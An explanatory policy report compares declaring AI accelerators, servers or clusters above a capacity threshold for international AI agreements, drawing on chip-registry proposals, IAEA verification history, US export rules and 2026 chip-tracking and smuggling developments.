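# Choosing the unit of declaration for AI hardware: accelerators, servers or clusters above a capacity threshold

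## What is being declared: accelerators, servers, clusters and their capacity

A unit of declaration is what counts as one entry when a state reports its AI hardware to other states or an international inspectorate. An agreement to limit or monitor AI development would probably depend on such reports, because training the most capable AI systems takes thousands of specialised chips. Other inputs to AI development are harder to track. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that electrical power has many other uses, while data and algorithms take up very little space.

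A clause obliging each party to "declare its AI hardware" must also define what counts as one entry. Otherwise, one government could list chips, another machines, and a third installations above a certain size. For the same equipment, the longest list could have thousands of times as many entries as the shortest, and an inspector could do different things with each list. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a model treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for halting the development of superintelligent AI. The treaty uses the cluster as its unit of declaration and sets the threshold at 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips or the equivalent.

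### From the chip to the building

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Graphics processing units (GPUs) such as the H100 are the best-known kind, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another. The category has no clear boundary. *Article II* from If Anyone Builds It, an earlier text of the MIRI draft, includes hardware not designed for AI that an owner could repurpose for it, and leaves the exact definition to an annex. Gaming computers also contain GPUs, and MIRI's *Summary* puts the H100 at only 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Even a rule that every accelerator must be declared therefore needs a cut-off, or it would cover home computers. Scher and colleagues accept that AI chips can't be sharply separated from other advanced chips, and rely on the total capacity of a cluster instead.

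A server is one machine holding several accelerators, along with ordinary processors, memory and power supplies. H100 servers commonly hold eight accelerators. Servers sit in racks, which for a long time were little more than cabinets. The newer GB200 NVL72 is a liquid-cooled rack of 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors that, according to NVIDIA, "acts as a single, massive GPU". It is built from "superchips", each joining two GPUs to one ordinary processor. An owner could honestly describe this rack as 72 accelerators, 36 superchips or one machine, and the MIRI draft calls it a server.

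Network links make the one-machine description plausible. When many chips train one model, each processes a share of the data or holds a share of the model, and the chips must exchange results before the next step can begin. Slow links leave them idle. Inside NVIDIA's NVL72, each GPU can exchange 1.8 terabytes per second with the other GPUs, 14 times what PCIe Gen5, the current standard connector inside ordinary computers, can carry. Links between racks are slower but can still be fast enough for tens of thousands of chips to share a task.

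A cluster is a set of accelerators connected so that they can work on one task. Definitions differ on how closely connected they must be, and the US government has used two tests. In 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, used physical volume. Its definition of a supercomputer, which KPMG quotes, covered systems above a set capacity within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly a cube 10.6 metres on a side. BIS's proposed reporting rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), used network speed instead. Machines belonged to one cluster if links of more than 300 gigabits per second joined them, directly or through other machines.

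Scher and colleagues use a broader definition, under which chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if someone has networked them to run workloads together. Baker and colleagues go further and count chips spread across many locations as one cluster if a single entity controls them, though they concede that this use of the word is unconventional. Two halls a few kilometres apart with a fast fibre link between them would be one cluster under the 2024 test but could not be one under the 2022 test.

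A data center is a building that can house one or more clusters, belonging to one or more owners, so a list of data centers can't serve as a list of clusters.

### Correctness and completeness

Baker and colleagues propose that organisations declare the large clusters they own and what they use them for. Checking the declared use depends on the hardware declaration, because nobody can check how chips are used without knowing where they are. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Article V*, the MIRI draft has states gather their chips into declared facilities so that monitors can follow the chips' use or confirm that they are switched off.

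After a state reports, the verifier must check that the declaration is correct and complete. To check correctness, an inspector takes an entry, goes to the address and compares the equipment with the description. Checking completeness means looking for equipment the state should have declared but didn't. That equipment has no entry or address to start from, so the evidence has to come from outside the declaration, for example from trade records or satellite images.

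Inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used to verify each location in a state's first report but tacitly assumed that the report was complete, according to an IAEA article (2003) by Richard Hooper, who managed the agency's reform of inspections. This worked well for declared material, but in the early 1990s Iraq was found to have a clandestine weapons programme. In 1991 the agency's board told it to verify that South Africa's first report was complete. Inspectors had to go through the operating histories of facilities, compare declared amounts with other information and resolve any discrepancies. South Africa cooperated, and the work eventually succeeded. North Korea cooperated at first, then less and less as problems surfaced, and in 2003 the agency still could not say whether its report was complete. The board reaffirmed in 1995 that inspections should cover both correctness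 and completeness, according to a Department of Energy timeline.

Hooper's account suggests that completeness is harder to verify, since this requires more cooperation than the inspected state may legally owe. It also shifted inspectors' attention from individual facilities to the state as a whole. The agency's current objectives for states with comprehensive agreements, listed in its glossary (IAEA (2022)), distinguish between diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Baker and colleagues, who adapted an IAEA framework, draw similar distinctions for AI. A state might misreport what a declared cluster is doing, leave out some of its uses, or hide a cluster altogether.

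The unit of declaration affects both jobs, and it affects completeness by determining what counts as undeclared. In the IAEA's usage, material is "undeclared" only if the state had a duty to declare it. Suppose a warehouse holds a group of accelerators just below the capacity at which clusters must be declared. Under a cluster rule, the owner has no duty to declare them, so a declaration that omits the warehouse is complete, but the same declaration would be incomplete under a rule that covers every accelerator.

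### Measuring capacity

Computing capacity is the number of arithmetic operations that hardware can perform per second. For AI, it is usually measured in floating-point operations, which are calculations on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP refers to a number of these operations, FLOP/s is the number per second, and one TFLOP/s is a trillion per second. The rate also depends on how many bits represent each number, since most chips calculate faster with fewer bits. FP16 is the 16-bit format.

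If Anyone Builds It's *Article II* rates one H100 at 990 TFLOP/s in FP16 and makes that the yardstick. A chip or cluster of any make then has a capacity of so many H100-equivalents. The same article converts this into Total Processing Performance (TPP), the measure in US export rules, by the formula

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Such a step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and by industry convention counts as two operations, hence the 2. An H100 performs 495 trillion of them per second in FP16, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. Multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from scoring higher merely because its maker quotes its speed on shorter numbers: twice as many 8-bit operations give the same result. Both parts of the formula exclude "sparsity", a shortcut that raises the advertised speed by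 skipping zeros.

Applicants for US export licences calculate a shipment's total capacity by adding up the TPP of every chip, under the regulations as CustomsMobile reproduces them, and the MIRI draft totals a cluster's capacity the same way. Scher and colleagues later lowered their figures for the H100 to 989 TFLOP/s and a TPP of 15,824, which makes no practical difference. More importantly, a cluster now also qualifies if its accelerators hold more memory than 16 H100s do (1,280 gigabytes), because chips with modest speed and plenty of memory could help an owner train a model across several small groups of chips.

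A capacity threshold applies to this speed. A training-compute threshold applies to something else, the total number of operations that go into training one model. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, treat the two as separate violations: a data center can be too large whatever it is doing, and a training run can be too large wherever it takes place. A simple product connects them:

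training compute = capacity × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the theoretical maximum that the hardware achieves on real work. At 50%, ten thousand H100s perform about 5 × 10^18 operations per second. They would take a little over two days to reach 10^24 operations, the total above which the MIRI draft prohibits training. Sixteen H100s would take four years, which is why Scher and colleagues expect a cap on unmonitored capacity to make prohibited training runs impractically slow. The cap is less effective against smaller runs, because the draft also requires approval for training above 10^22 operations, which sixteen H100s could reach in about two weeks.

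A 2024 proposal by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. At half utilisation, a cluster right at the capacity threshold would reach the training threshold in about 23 days.

An owner can use only the capacity threshold to determine whether a piece of hardware belongs in a declaration, since the hardware has a speed before anyone trains anything on it. But a cluster's speed changes whenever somebody adds a rack, while an accelerator's rated speed stays roughly what it was at the factory. In BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a commenter complained that a Chinese installation below the supercomputer threshold could be "quietly upgraded" past it later, which made detection difficult for exporters.

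### One site, declared three ways

A site with 10,000 H100s in eight-chip servers, all on one fast network, would be 10,000 entries if declared by accelerator, 1,250 by server and one by cluster. The cluster entry would have a capacity of 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 9.9 × 10^18 operations per second. The site would not have been declared under the American proposal, because a cluster needed about 101,000 H100s to exceed the threshold of 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic.

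Suppose the owner then moves 500 of the chips to another site. A chip registry records each accelerator's identifier, owner and location, so the location should change in 500 entries. If the owner doesn't report the move, an inspector who checks the whole list can identify the 500 missing chips. If those chips later turn up in another country, their identifiers link them to the original site.

If servers are the unit, whether a count reveals that 500 accelerators are missing depends on how they were removed. Five hundred accelerators fill 62 servers and half of another. If the owner removes whole servers, the count drops from 1,250 to 1,188 and inspectors can easily see the loss. If technicians instead take four accelerators out of each of 125 servers, all 1,250 servers remain in their racks, and inspectors would have to open or test them to find that accelerators are missing.

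The cluster declaration still has one entry. If that entry includes a capacity figure, the figure should fall by 5%; if it records only that the site exceeds the threshold, it doesn't change. Whether the 500 H100s need an entry at their destination depends on the threshold. They are far above the MIRI threshold and would need their own entry. Baker and colleagues mean thousands of chips when they speak of large-scale clusters, and with a threshold in the thousands, the 500 could go undeclared without anyone breaking a rule.

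A list of accelerators also doesn't show how the machines are connected. Ten thousand identifiers at one address might belong to a single training cluster or to 1,250 servers that the owner rents out separately. A cluster entry distinguishes the two cases, because somebody had to establish that the machines were connected before writing it.

A dishonest owner with a second site could also use what the IAEA calls borrowing, which is moving similar material between facilities to cover a diversion while inspectors are present. For example, the owner could bring in 500 H100s from the second site the week before a visit. A count of chips, servers or total capacity would then match the declaration. Checking identifiers would expose the substitution, and inspecting both sites simultaneously might too.

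Given these trade-offs, drafters can require an entry for every accelerator, for every server or rack, or only for clusters above a capacity threshold, or they can use different units at different stages of the hardware's life. These four options differ in how much reporting they require, how easily an owner can avoid reporting by splitting hardware into smaller groups, and what a verifier can count.

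## The case for declaring every accelerator

If a treaty requires states to declare every accelerator, each chip has its own entry from the time it leaves the factory until it is destroyed. Supporters of this rule mainly value the total count it provides. A verifier who knows how many chips manufacturers have produced, and where each one should be, can notice that some are missing. With only a list of clusters or servers, the verifier can check the items on it but has no total to compare them with.

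### Chip directories and chip accounts

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a directory of chip owners as part of a larger scheme for detecting prohibited training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of the part of an AI model in its memory, and its owner would keep records of every training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of the owner's chips and check that the saved copies matched the records. This works only if inspectors draw the sample from all the owner's chips. An owner with 10,000 chips who declares 8,000 could run prohibited training on the other 2,000, and inspectors could examine every declared chip without finding out.

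The directory would close this gap. Shavit thinks it may be fairly easy to count the world's output of advanced chips, because so few factories make them. From the factory onwards, the most recent holder of a wafer or chip would have to answer for it if it went missing. When a chip reached its final owner, the directory would list its identifier under that owner's name, and the owner would have to report any later resale or damage. All sides would have to trust the directory, so Shavit suggests that an international consortium of governments monitor the supply chain, much as the IAEA inspects on behalf of its members.

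In an annex to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) sets out the idea as obligations in a hypothetical treaty. Each state would notify an international organisation of the cutting-edge AI chips in its territory, giving their locations, technical specifications and unique identifiers, and would keep this information up to date. It would also have to declare the machines that make the chips and ensure that the chips have certain design features, including the identifier. It could keep chips of data-center quality only in production facilities, data centers, storage facilities and facilities that destroy chips, or in transit between them for a limited time.

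The restriction on location makes violations easier to recognise. If an inspector found a crate of H100s in an office building, their location alone would put them in breach of Baker's rule. Under a cluster rule, she would have to work out their combined capacity, and perhaps how their owner had connected them, before she could call them undeclared.

Baker wrote the annex to show that verifiers could rely mainly on methods that have worked in nuclear arms control, and he said it was not a policy suggestion. He found that the strongest verification system for each type of nuclear treaty has had no known major failures, whereas an older system that focused on declared facilities repeatedly missed secret ones. But all the strong systems grew out of weaker ones, so drafters probably shouldn't expect a complete account of chips from the start.

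### Why track chips and not data centers

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that a verifier could reliably find the data centers that matter. If developers can train one model across several sites, a violator doesn't need one enormous building, and sites of about 5,000 chips become a concern. They estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much power as 5,500 American homes use. They cite a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts, so many existing buildings could supply enough power. A government could also power a site with something like a naval reactor, of which the US has at least 100.

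These figures are from 2023 and 2024, and developments since then have mostly strengthened the argument. Companies have built many more large data centers, and newer chips need less power for the same work. If efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year, the rate Scher and Thiergart used, hardware equal to 5,000 H100s would need only about 2.3 megawatts two years later. Cooling may be an exception, because NVIDIA's newer NVL72 racks are liquid-cooled, which might make a site full of the latest hardware somewhat easier to recognise. Scher and Thiergart had expected fast air-cooled chips to remain available, and thought a state could disguise its cooling equipment anyway.

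Scher and Thiergart also argue that chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate. If states had to declare every data center above 5 megawatts, they would have to list hundreds or thousands of buildings, including some that run classified government networks. Most would hold few AI chips or none, so inspectors would often search buildings without finding any. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that more than 80% of data-center power went to uses other than AI, based on a Goldman Sachs estimate. AI has driven much of the construction since then, so its share is almost certainly larger now and the argument is weaker. The argument also has less force against declaring clusters, since a state that declares only clusters of AI chips would leave out the other data centers too.

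Their last argument is that few companies can make advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart counted fewer than 20 factories necessary for AI chip production in 2024. A year earlier, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen that could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the size used for efficient training chips. Both counts are now dated, but such factories cost billions of dollars and take years to build, so the number is probably still small enough to monitor. If inspectors can count the chips leaving these factories, they can learn the world total without having to find the data centers.

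A secret factory would make that total wrong. Shavit's proposal therefore depends on countries being able to detect each other's new factories, for example by tracking sales of the lithography machines that print circuits onto wafers. Wafers could also disappear on their way to the plants that cut them up and package the chips. These plants are more numerous and more widely spread than the factories, so Shavit would require secure transport at each step.

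Scher and Thiergart would also monitor data centers. They expect chip tracking to be more reliable when the suspected violator is a state, while monitoring data centers may be enough for a government that is regulating its own companies. Aaron Scher later co-wrote the MIRI draft treaty, which requires clusters to be declared, although its threshold is low enough that three ordinary H100 servers on one site would exceed it.

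### From manufacture to destruction

Neither Shavit nor Baker sets out every step of a registry, so the sequence below combines their proposals. Baker would require states to notify the international organisation, so companies would presumably report to a national authority, which would pass the information on.

| Event | Who reports it | Change to the chip's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Manufacturer | New entry with identifier, specification and location |
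| First sale | Seller and buyer | New owner; chip marked as in transit |
| Installation | Data-center operator | Address of the data center |
| Resale or move | Old holder and new holder | New owner, new location or both |
| Failure | Data-center operator | Chip marked as failed; entry stays open |
| Destruction | Facility that destroys the chip, with an inspector or camera present | Entry closed |

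When two parties report the same event, the registry's staff can compare their reports. If a seller reports shipping 1,000 chips and the buyer reports receiving 960, the staff know which 40 identifiers to look for. Accelerators often go first to server makers such as Dell and Super Micro, which build them into machines before a data center receives them. These companies would need to record which identifiers went into which server.

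Chips are hardest to follow while they are in transit or storage. Remote checks require a working chip that can respond to a query. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that such checks provide little visibility during shipping and warehousing, before the chips are deployed. Baker suggests cameras throughout transit and GPS devices on the vehicles. He also considers that an owner could evade inspection by always claiming to have just shipped the chips that inspectors ask to see. To prevent this, a treaty could require each facility to keep chips for a minimum period after receiving them.

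After a chip has been resold several times, it may be unclear who should report that it is in the wrong place. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends making one body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, however often the chip changes hands. In the American system, that body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. An international registry would need a body that rival governments trust.

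An operator could hide diversion by reporting working chips as failed. If it reports 300 failures a year among 10,000 accelerators, it might have 200 broken chips and 100 working ones to move elsewhere. A broken chip can't answer a remote query, so the registry's staff can't easily tell the two groups apart. The entry for a chip reported as failed should therefore stay open until someone has confirmed the chip's destruction. Shavit would have the verifier or the consortium investigate if one owner reported losing many chips. Baker proposes that inspectors attend the destruction or that facilities install unattended cameras. Alternatively, owners could be required to store old chips until they are too obsolete to be worth diverting.

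This would produce many reports, but Shavit thinks the owners who had to file them could manage the work. Because the chips are expensive and need a lot of power and cooling, data-center operators buy most of them, and these organisations are used to keeping track of equipment. He would allow an exemption for individuals as long as they own only a small fraction of the total.

### Copied identifiers and chips already sold

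The registry tracks chips by their identifiers. If the identifier were only a serial number, an owner could try to evade the registry by removing the number or copying one from a declared chip onto an undeclared chip. Removing it wouldn't help much if inspectors later found the chip, because every accelerator would be required to have an identifier, and a missing one would itself be evidence of a violation.

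Copying is more serious. One solution is to pair the identifier with a secret cryptographic key stored inside the chip. The verifier sends a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the verifier checks the signature. Someone who has copied only the identifier can't produce a valid signature.

This protection depends on the key staying secret. Shavit warns about side-channel attacks, which recover a key from physical traces such as a chip's power consumption. Scher and Thiergart regard key theft as the main security problem for remote location checks. With a stolen key, an owner could have another computer answer from the declared site while the real chip worked elsewhere. A powerful state might also tamper with the chips before they reached their owners, a problem Shavit doesn't claim to solve.

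Physical inspections make these tricks harder, because the owner must also put something convincing in the empty slot. Avellar argues that a check can be valuable even if some people can evade it, as long as it makes evasion more expensive. This argument is stronger for smuggling, which has to be profitable, than for a secret government programme with a large budget.

The chips already in use pose a bigger difficulty. In 2023, Shavit wrote that manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his scheme needed, and that governments might not be able to locate some of them. Manufacturers have since sold millions more. Smugglers have moved some of these chips without leaving accurate records. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia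 through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. CSET considers it beyond dispute that chips are reaching unauthorised countries, including China, but says the exact volume is unknown.

For older chips, Scher and Thiergart propose a stocktake. Owners would report their chips, inspectors would visit to count them, and cameras would help ensure that nobody removed them. They also urge governments to start tracking H100 resales early, and to encourage universities and small companies to move their chips into large data centers so that inspectors would have fewer owners to deal with. The stocktake would give the registry an opening balance, but verifying that the balance was complete would be difficult, as it was for the IAEA in South Africa.

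Even a very good stocktake could leave a dangerous number of chips unaccounted for. If sales records listed 5 million older accelerators and inspectors found 99% of them, 50,000 would still be missing. Those might be scrap, or some might be in a secret facility. If all 50,000 were H100s and a violator ran them together at half their theoretical speed, they would reach 10^24 operations, the MIRI draft's limit for training, in about 11 hours.

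Declaring clusters would leave the same gap, since hidden chips can form hidden clusters, but the chip registry would at least show how large the gap is. Shavit expects older chips to become less important as newer ones get faster. Until then, verifiers can't be sure of detecting a training run small enough for the missing chips to carry out.

### Which chips count as AI chips

Researchers and regulators distinguish accelerators from other chips in different ways. Shavit does so partly by the speed of their connections to other chips, a test that includes data-center chips such as NVIDIA's H100 and excludes gaming GPUs such as the RTX 4090. Scher and Thiergart adopt the criteria in US export controls, which are based on a chip's total performance, its performance relative to its size, and whether the manufacturer markets it for data centers.

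The same chip can be classified differently under these tests. In its 2023 revision of the export rules, BIS set the main performance line at a Total Processing Performance of 4,800. The RTX 4090 scores about 5,300, so the rules covered the chip that Shavit used as his example of consumer hardware. Manufacturers can also influence the result of each test by designing a chip just below a performance line, slowing down its connections, or changing how they advertise it. BIS has already had to revise its original criteria, and Scher and Thiergart expect that advances in technology could make any definition outdated.

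They are particularly concerned that owners might pool large numbers of gaming GPUs to train a model, much as people have pooled computers to mine cryptocurrency. Adding gaming GPUs to the registry would extend monitoring into people's homes, and Shavit considers surveillance of personal computers ethically unacceptable. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice anyone gathering large numbers of consumer chips. Baker leaves the exact definition open, but says states may need extra measures to let individuals keep ordinary chips without creating a loophole.

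Declaring every accelerator would be easier for drafters than setting a cluster threshold in at least one way. Since a chip's rated speed is fixed at the factory, officials could decide once for each model whether it must be declared, then publish a list. Owners would only need to check whether their chips were on it, without calculating combined capacity or deciding whether a network link made two groups of chips into one. The list would need regular updates as new products appeared, and governments would probably argue over chips near the cutoff speed.

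### Chip tracking in late 2026

No international registry of accelerators exists, and most current work on tracking comes from American efforts to stop smuggling to China. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report of one simple method, in which US authorities secretly placed tracking devices in selected shipments. A device in a crate can show where the crate went, but it can't track the chips once someone has unpacked them.

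Researchers have concentrated on a method that uses the delay in a chip's reply. A server at a known location sends the chip a message and measures how long the signed answer takes to return. This gives an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server within 4 milliseconds can't be more than about 400 kilometres from it. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make the reply travel faster. Measurements from several servers narrow down the area. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report, describes this method as harder to fake than GPS, though less precise, and recommends combining it with a centralised chip registry.

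CSET recommends a central system of this kind, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It concludes that the cost would be significant but feasible, and warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. One shortcoming is precision, since CSET estimates the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, which is often what an export official needs to know, but a treaty inspector might have to visit a site to find out which of two neighbouring buildings holds a chip.

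She may also learn little about the chip's use from its location. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might be running cloud services for an American firm or might belong to a training cluster controlled by a middleman linked to China. A registry could help by recording the owner as well as the location, but it would still not show who was renting the chip or what they were running on it.

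On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the US to verify the identity and location of their chips with its Fleet Intelligence software. It gave no date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* that the records feed into BIS audits and that the software covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. That is a start, but it is only about the number of H100s that a single cluster would have needed to reach the reporting threshold BIS proposed in 2024.

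Some sellers seem willing to accept the software. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), an executive at an American reseller with customers in Malaysia said his company would adopt it if this helped customers get approval to buy GPUs. He was more worried that new US export rules would slow sales to honest customers.

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the bill covers export classes 3A090 and 4A090, which include advanced chips and computers containing them. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. In March 2026, a House committee passed a version that would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require security mechanisms for covered products sent abroad. *Basic Problems With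 the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that remote location checks are only one of several options, and that another, "periodic" on-site audits, need not be unannounced. An owner with advance notice can move hardware before inspectors arrive.

The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said NVIDIA representatives had privately told him the company could implement the requirements. He had nothing from them in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

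The Act was not yet law in early December 2026, but congressional leaders had agreed to add it to the annual defense bill. Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal writes that the Act would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent to other countries.

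Avellar suggests that methods developed for export controls could later help monitor international AI agreements, though they would need much wider coverage. The Chip Security Act applies to American products in foreign countries, while a treaty registry would also have to list the accelerators in American data centers and those that Chinese companies make and use in China.

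## The case for declaring servers and racks

No prominent proposal for an AI agreement appears to use the server as its main unit of declaration. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the verification measures in eight proposals into categories. Seven of the proposals include a registry of chip locations and six would track chip production, but there is no category for a server registry. The categories are broad, so a proposal may mention server registries in its details, but nobody seems to have argued for them at length.

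The case for declaring servers rests on how the industry already handles AI hardware. Many accelerators reach data centers already built into servers, and technicians install, cable and power each server as a unit. Avellar suggests that before an inspection of exported chips, a data center should send the inspectors a rack map and an inventory with serial numbers. Data centers in one US scheme for pre-approved foreign buyers must already keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. Many operators could probably fill in a server declaration from records they already keep. If all their servers held eight accelerators, the declaration would have an eighth as many entries as a list of chips. An inspector could also count the servers without opening them.

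### Inside a server and a rack

An eight-GPU H100 server has a metal case about 36 centimetres high and draws up to about 10 kilowatts. The GPUs sit side by side on a shared circuit board, each under its own heat sink, and four switch chips on the board carry data between them. The rest of the case holds two ordinary processors, memory, storage drives, network cards, fans and power supplies. Technicians can replace most of these parts, including individual GPUs.

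A GPU taken from such a server won't fit into a desktop computer, because it needs the shared board for power and connections. This favours declaring servers, since a server is close to the smallest unit that can do any work. But NVIDIA has also sold the H100 as a card that fits a standard slot, which a thief or smuggler could use in many ordinary machines.

The GB200 NVL72 rack has 18 compute trays that slide in and out, each containing four GPUs and two ordinary processors. Nine more trays hold the switches that connect the GPUs, and thousands of copper cables run down the back. The GPUs share circuit boards with the processors, so a technician would normally remove a whole board or tray, taking out two or four GPUs at once. A technician can remove GPUs from the older server one at a time.

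Baker and colleagues define an AI server as an enclosed unit of accelerators with their supporting chips and equipment. Each compute tray fits that description, so a rack with 18 trays would contain 18 servers. Under the MIRI draft, the whole rack is one server. An owner of 1,000 such racks could declare either 1,000 servers or 18,000, so a treaty would have to specify which definition applies.

### Chips and computers in US export rules

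American export controls have separate entries for AI chips and for the computers that contain them. Entry 3A090 covers the chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives its text as revised that February. The stricter category, 3A090.a, covers chips with a performance score of 4,800 or more, and chips that score 1,600 or more if their performance per square millimetre is high enough. The exporter scores each chip separately by adding up all its processing units, however many chips are in the shipment.

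Entry 4A090 covers computers, assemblies and components containing chips, "any of which meets or exceeds the limits in 3A090.a". One H100 is enough to put a server on the list, so a server with eight GPUs or a full rack with 72 is classified the same way as a server with one. The entry prevents exporters from avoiding the chip controls by shipping chips inside machines, but it doesn't measure the machine as a whole. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) still cites the two entries together.

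An older American export-control entry, 4A003, rates the whole computer. It covers digital computers above 70 "weighted teraflops", a measure based on the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific computing. It also covers assemblies that an exporter ships separately, if their makers designed them to exceed the limit when combined. So American officials already had a way to regulate whole machines when they chose to regulate AI hardware by the chip.

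BIS also had trouble keeping the two lists consistent. In October 2023, it accidentally left out the paragraph on computers containing the less powerful listed chips. Because of another mistake, some computers already under near-worldwide controls needed a licence for fewer countries if they contained a listed AI chip, so adding a chip could have made them easier to export. BIS corrected both errors in April 2024 and said it wanted to stop exporters from inserting a chip to change a computer's classification.

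A treaty with separate entries for chips and servers could go wrong in similar ways. Its drafters would need to specify that declaring a server doesn't remove any duty to declare the chips inside it. They would also need a rule against double counting, because an accelerator installed in a server would otherwise appear in both totals.

### How much capacity one server holds

The main weakness of the server as a unit is that its capacity varies widely. The table compares four machines in H100-equivalents (990 TFLOP/s each). The third column counts whatever the maker sells as one machine as one server, while the last column counts each enclosed case or tray as a server.

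| Machine | Accelerators | H100-equivalents per machine | H100-equivalents per case or tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-H100 server | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Eight-B200 server | 8 | 18 | 18 |
| NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 164–182 | 9–10 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 233–303 | 5–6 |

The ranges come from different ratings for the same hardware. NVIDIA rates the B200 at 2,250 TFLOP/s in an eight-GPU server, and 72 GPUs at that speed equal 164 H100-equivalents. Its specification for the NVL72 implies 2,500 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 182 H100-equivalents for the rack. The headline figure in that specification is twice as high because it includes sparsity, so an owner who copied it into a declaration would report double the rack's capacity. CloudMatrix equals 233 H100-equivalents at 600 TFLOP/s per chip, but Huawei advertises about 300,000 TFLOP/s for the whole machine, or 303 H100-equivalents.

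Even at the lower ratings, one NVL72 has as much capacity as 20 of the older eight-H100 servers. Two of those servers reach but do not exceed the MIRI threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, while one NVL72 has about ten times that capacity. Suppose a treaty exempted anyone with two servers or fewer. Running at half their theoretical speed, two H100 servers would take four years to reach the draft's training limit, but two NVL72s would take a little over two months.

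CloudMatrix is even harder to classify as a single server. It fills 16 racks, 12 with computing equipment and four with network switches. Its 384 accelerators sit in 48 separate cases, each holding eight accelerators and four ordinary processors. Huawei sells it as one system because fast links let the chips work closely together, but an inspector would see a row of cabinets.

Drafters could make the unit more stable by counting cases and trays. The capacities in the last column differ by a factor of less than four, compared with nearly 40 in the column before it. But a list of trays wouldn't show that 18 of them form one tightly connected machine, which matters for training. The capacity of a case also grows with each generation of chips. An eight-B200 server is much the same kind of machine as an eight-H100 server and has the same number of GPUs, but a single B200 server is enough to exceed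 the MIRI threshold.

### Swapped chips, empty slots and custom machines

If a technician replaces a working H100 with a broken one and takes the working chip away, the server still appears to hold eight. Routine repairs make such a swap somewhat harder to notice. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 NVIDIA GPUs at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 accelerators would need about 45 replacements a year. None of these would require updating a server declaration, but 45 updates a year is little work, so avoiding them is a weak reason to leave out chip identifiers.

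Whole servers can also be faked. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI hardware to China. According to Avellar's account of the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already left for China. The replicas had manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Anyone who only counted machines and read the labels could have found nothing missing. Avellar recommends checking that the equipment works and inspecting the labels for tampering. Having powered-on chips prove their identity cryptographically would be a stronger check, but inspectors would then be verifying chips as well as servers.

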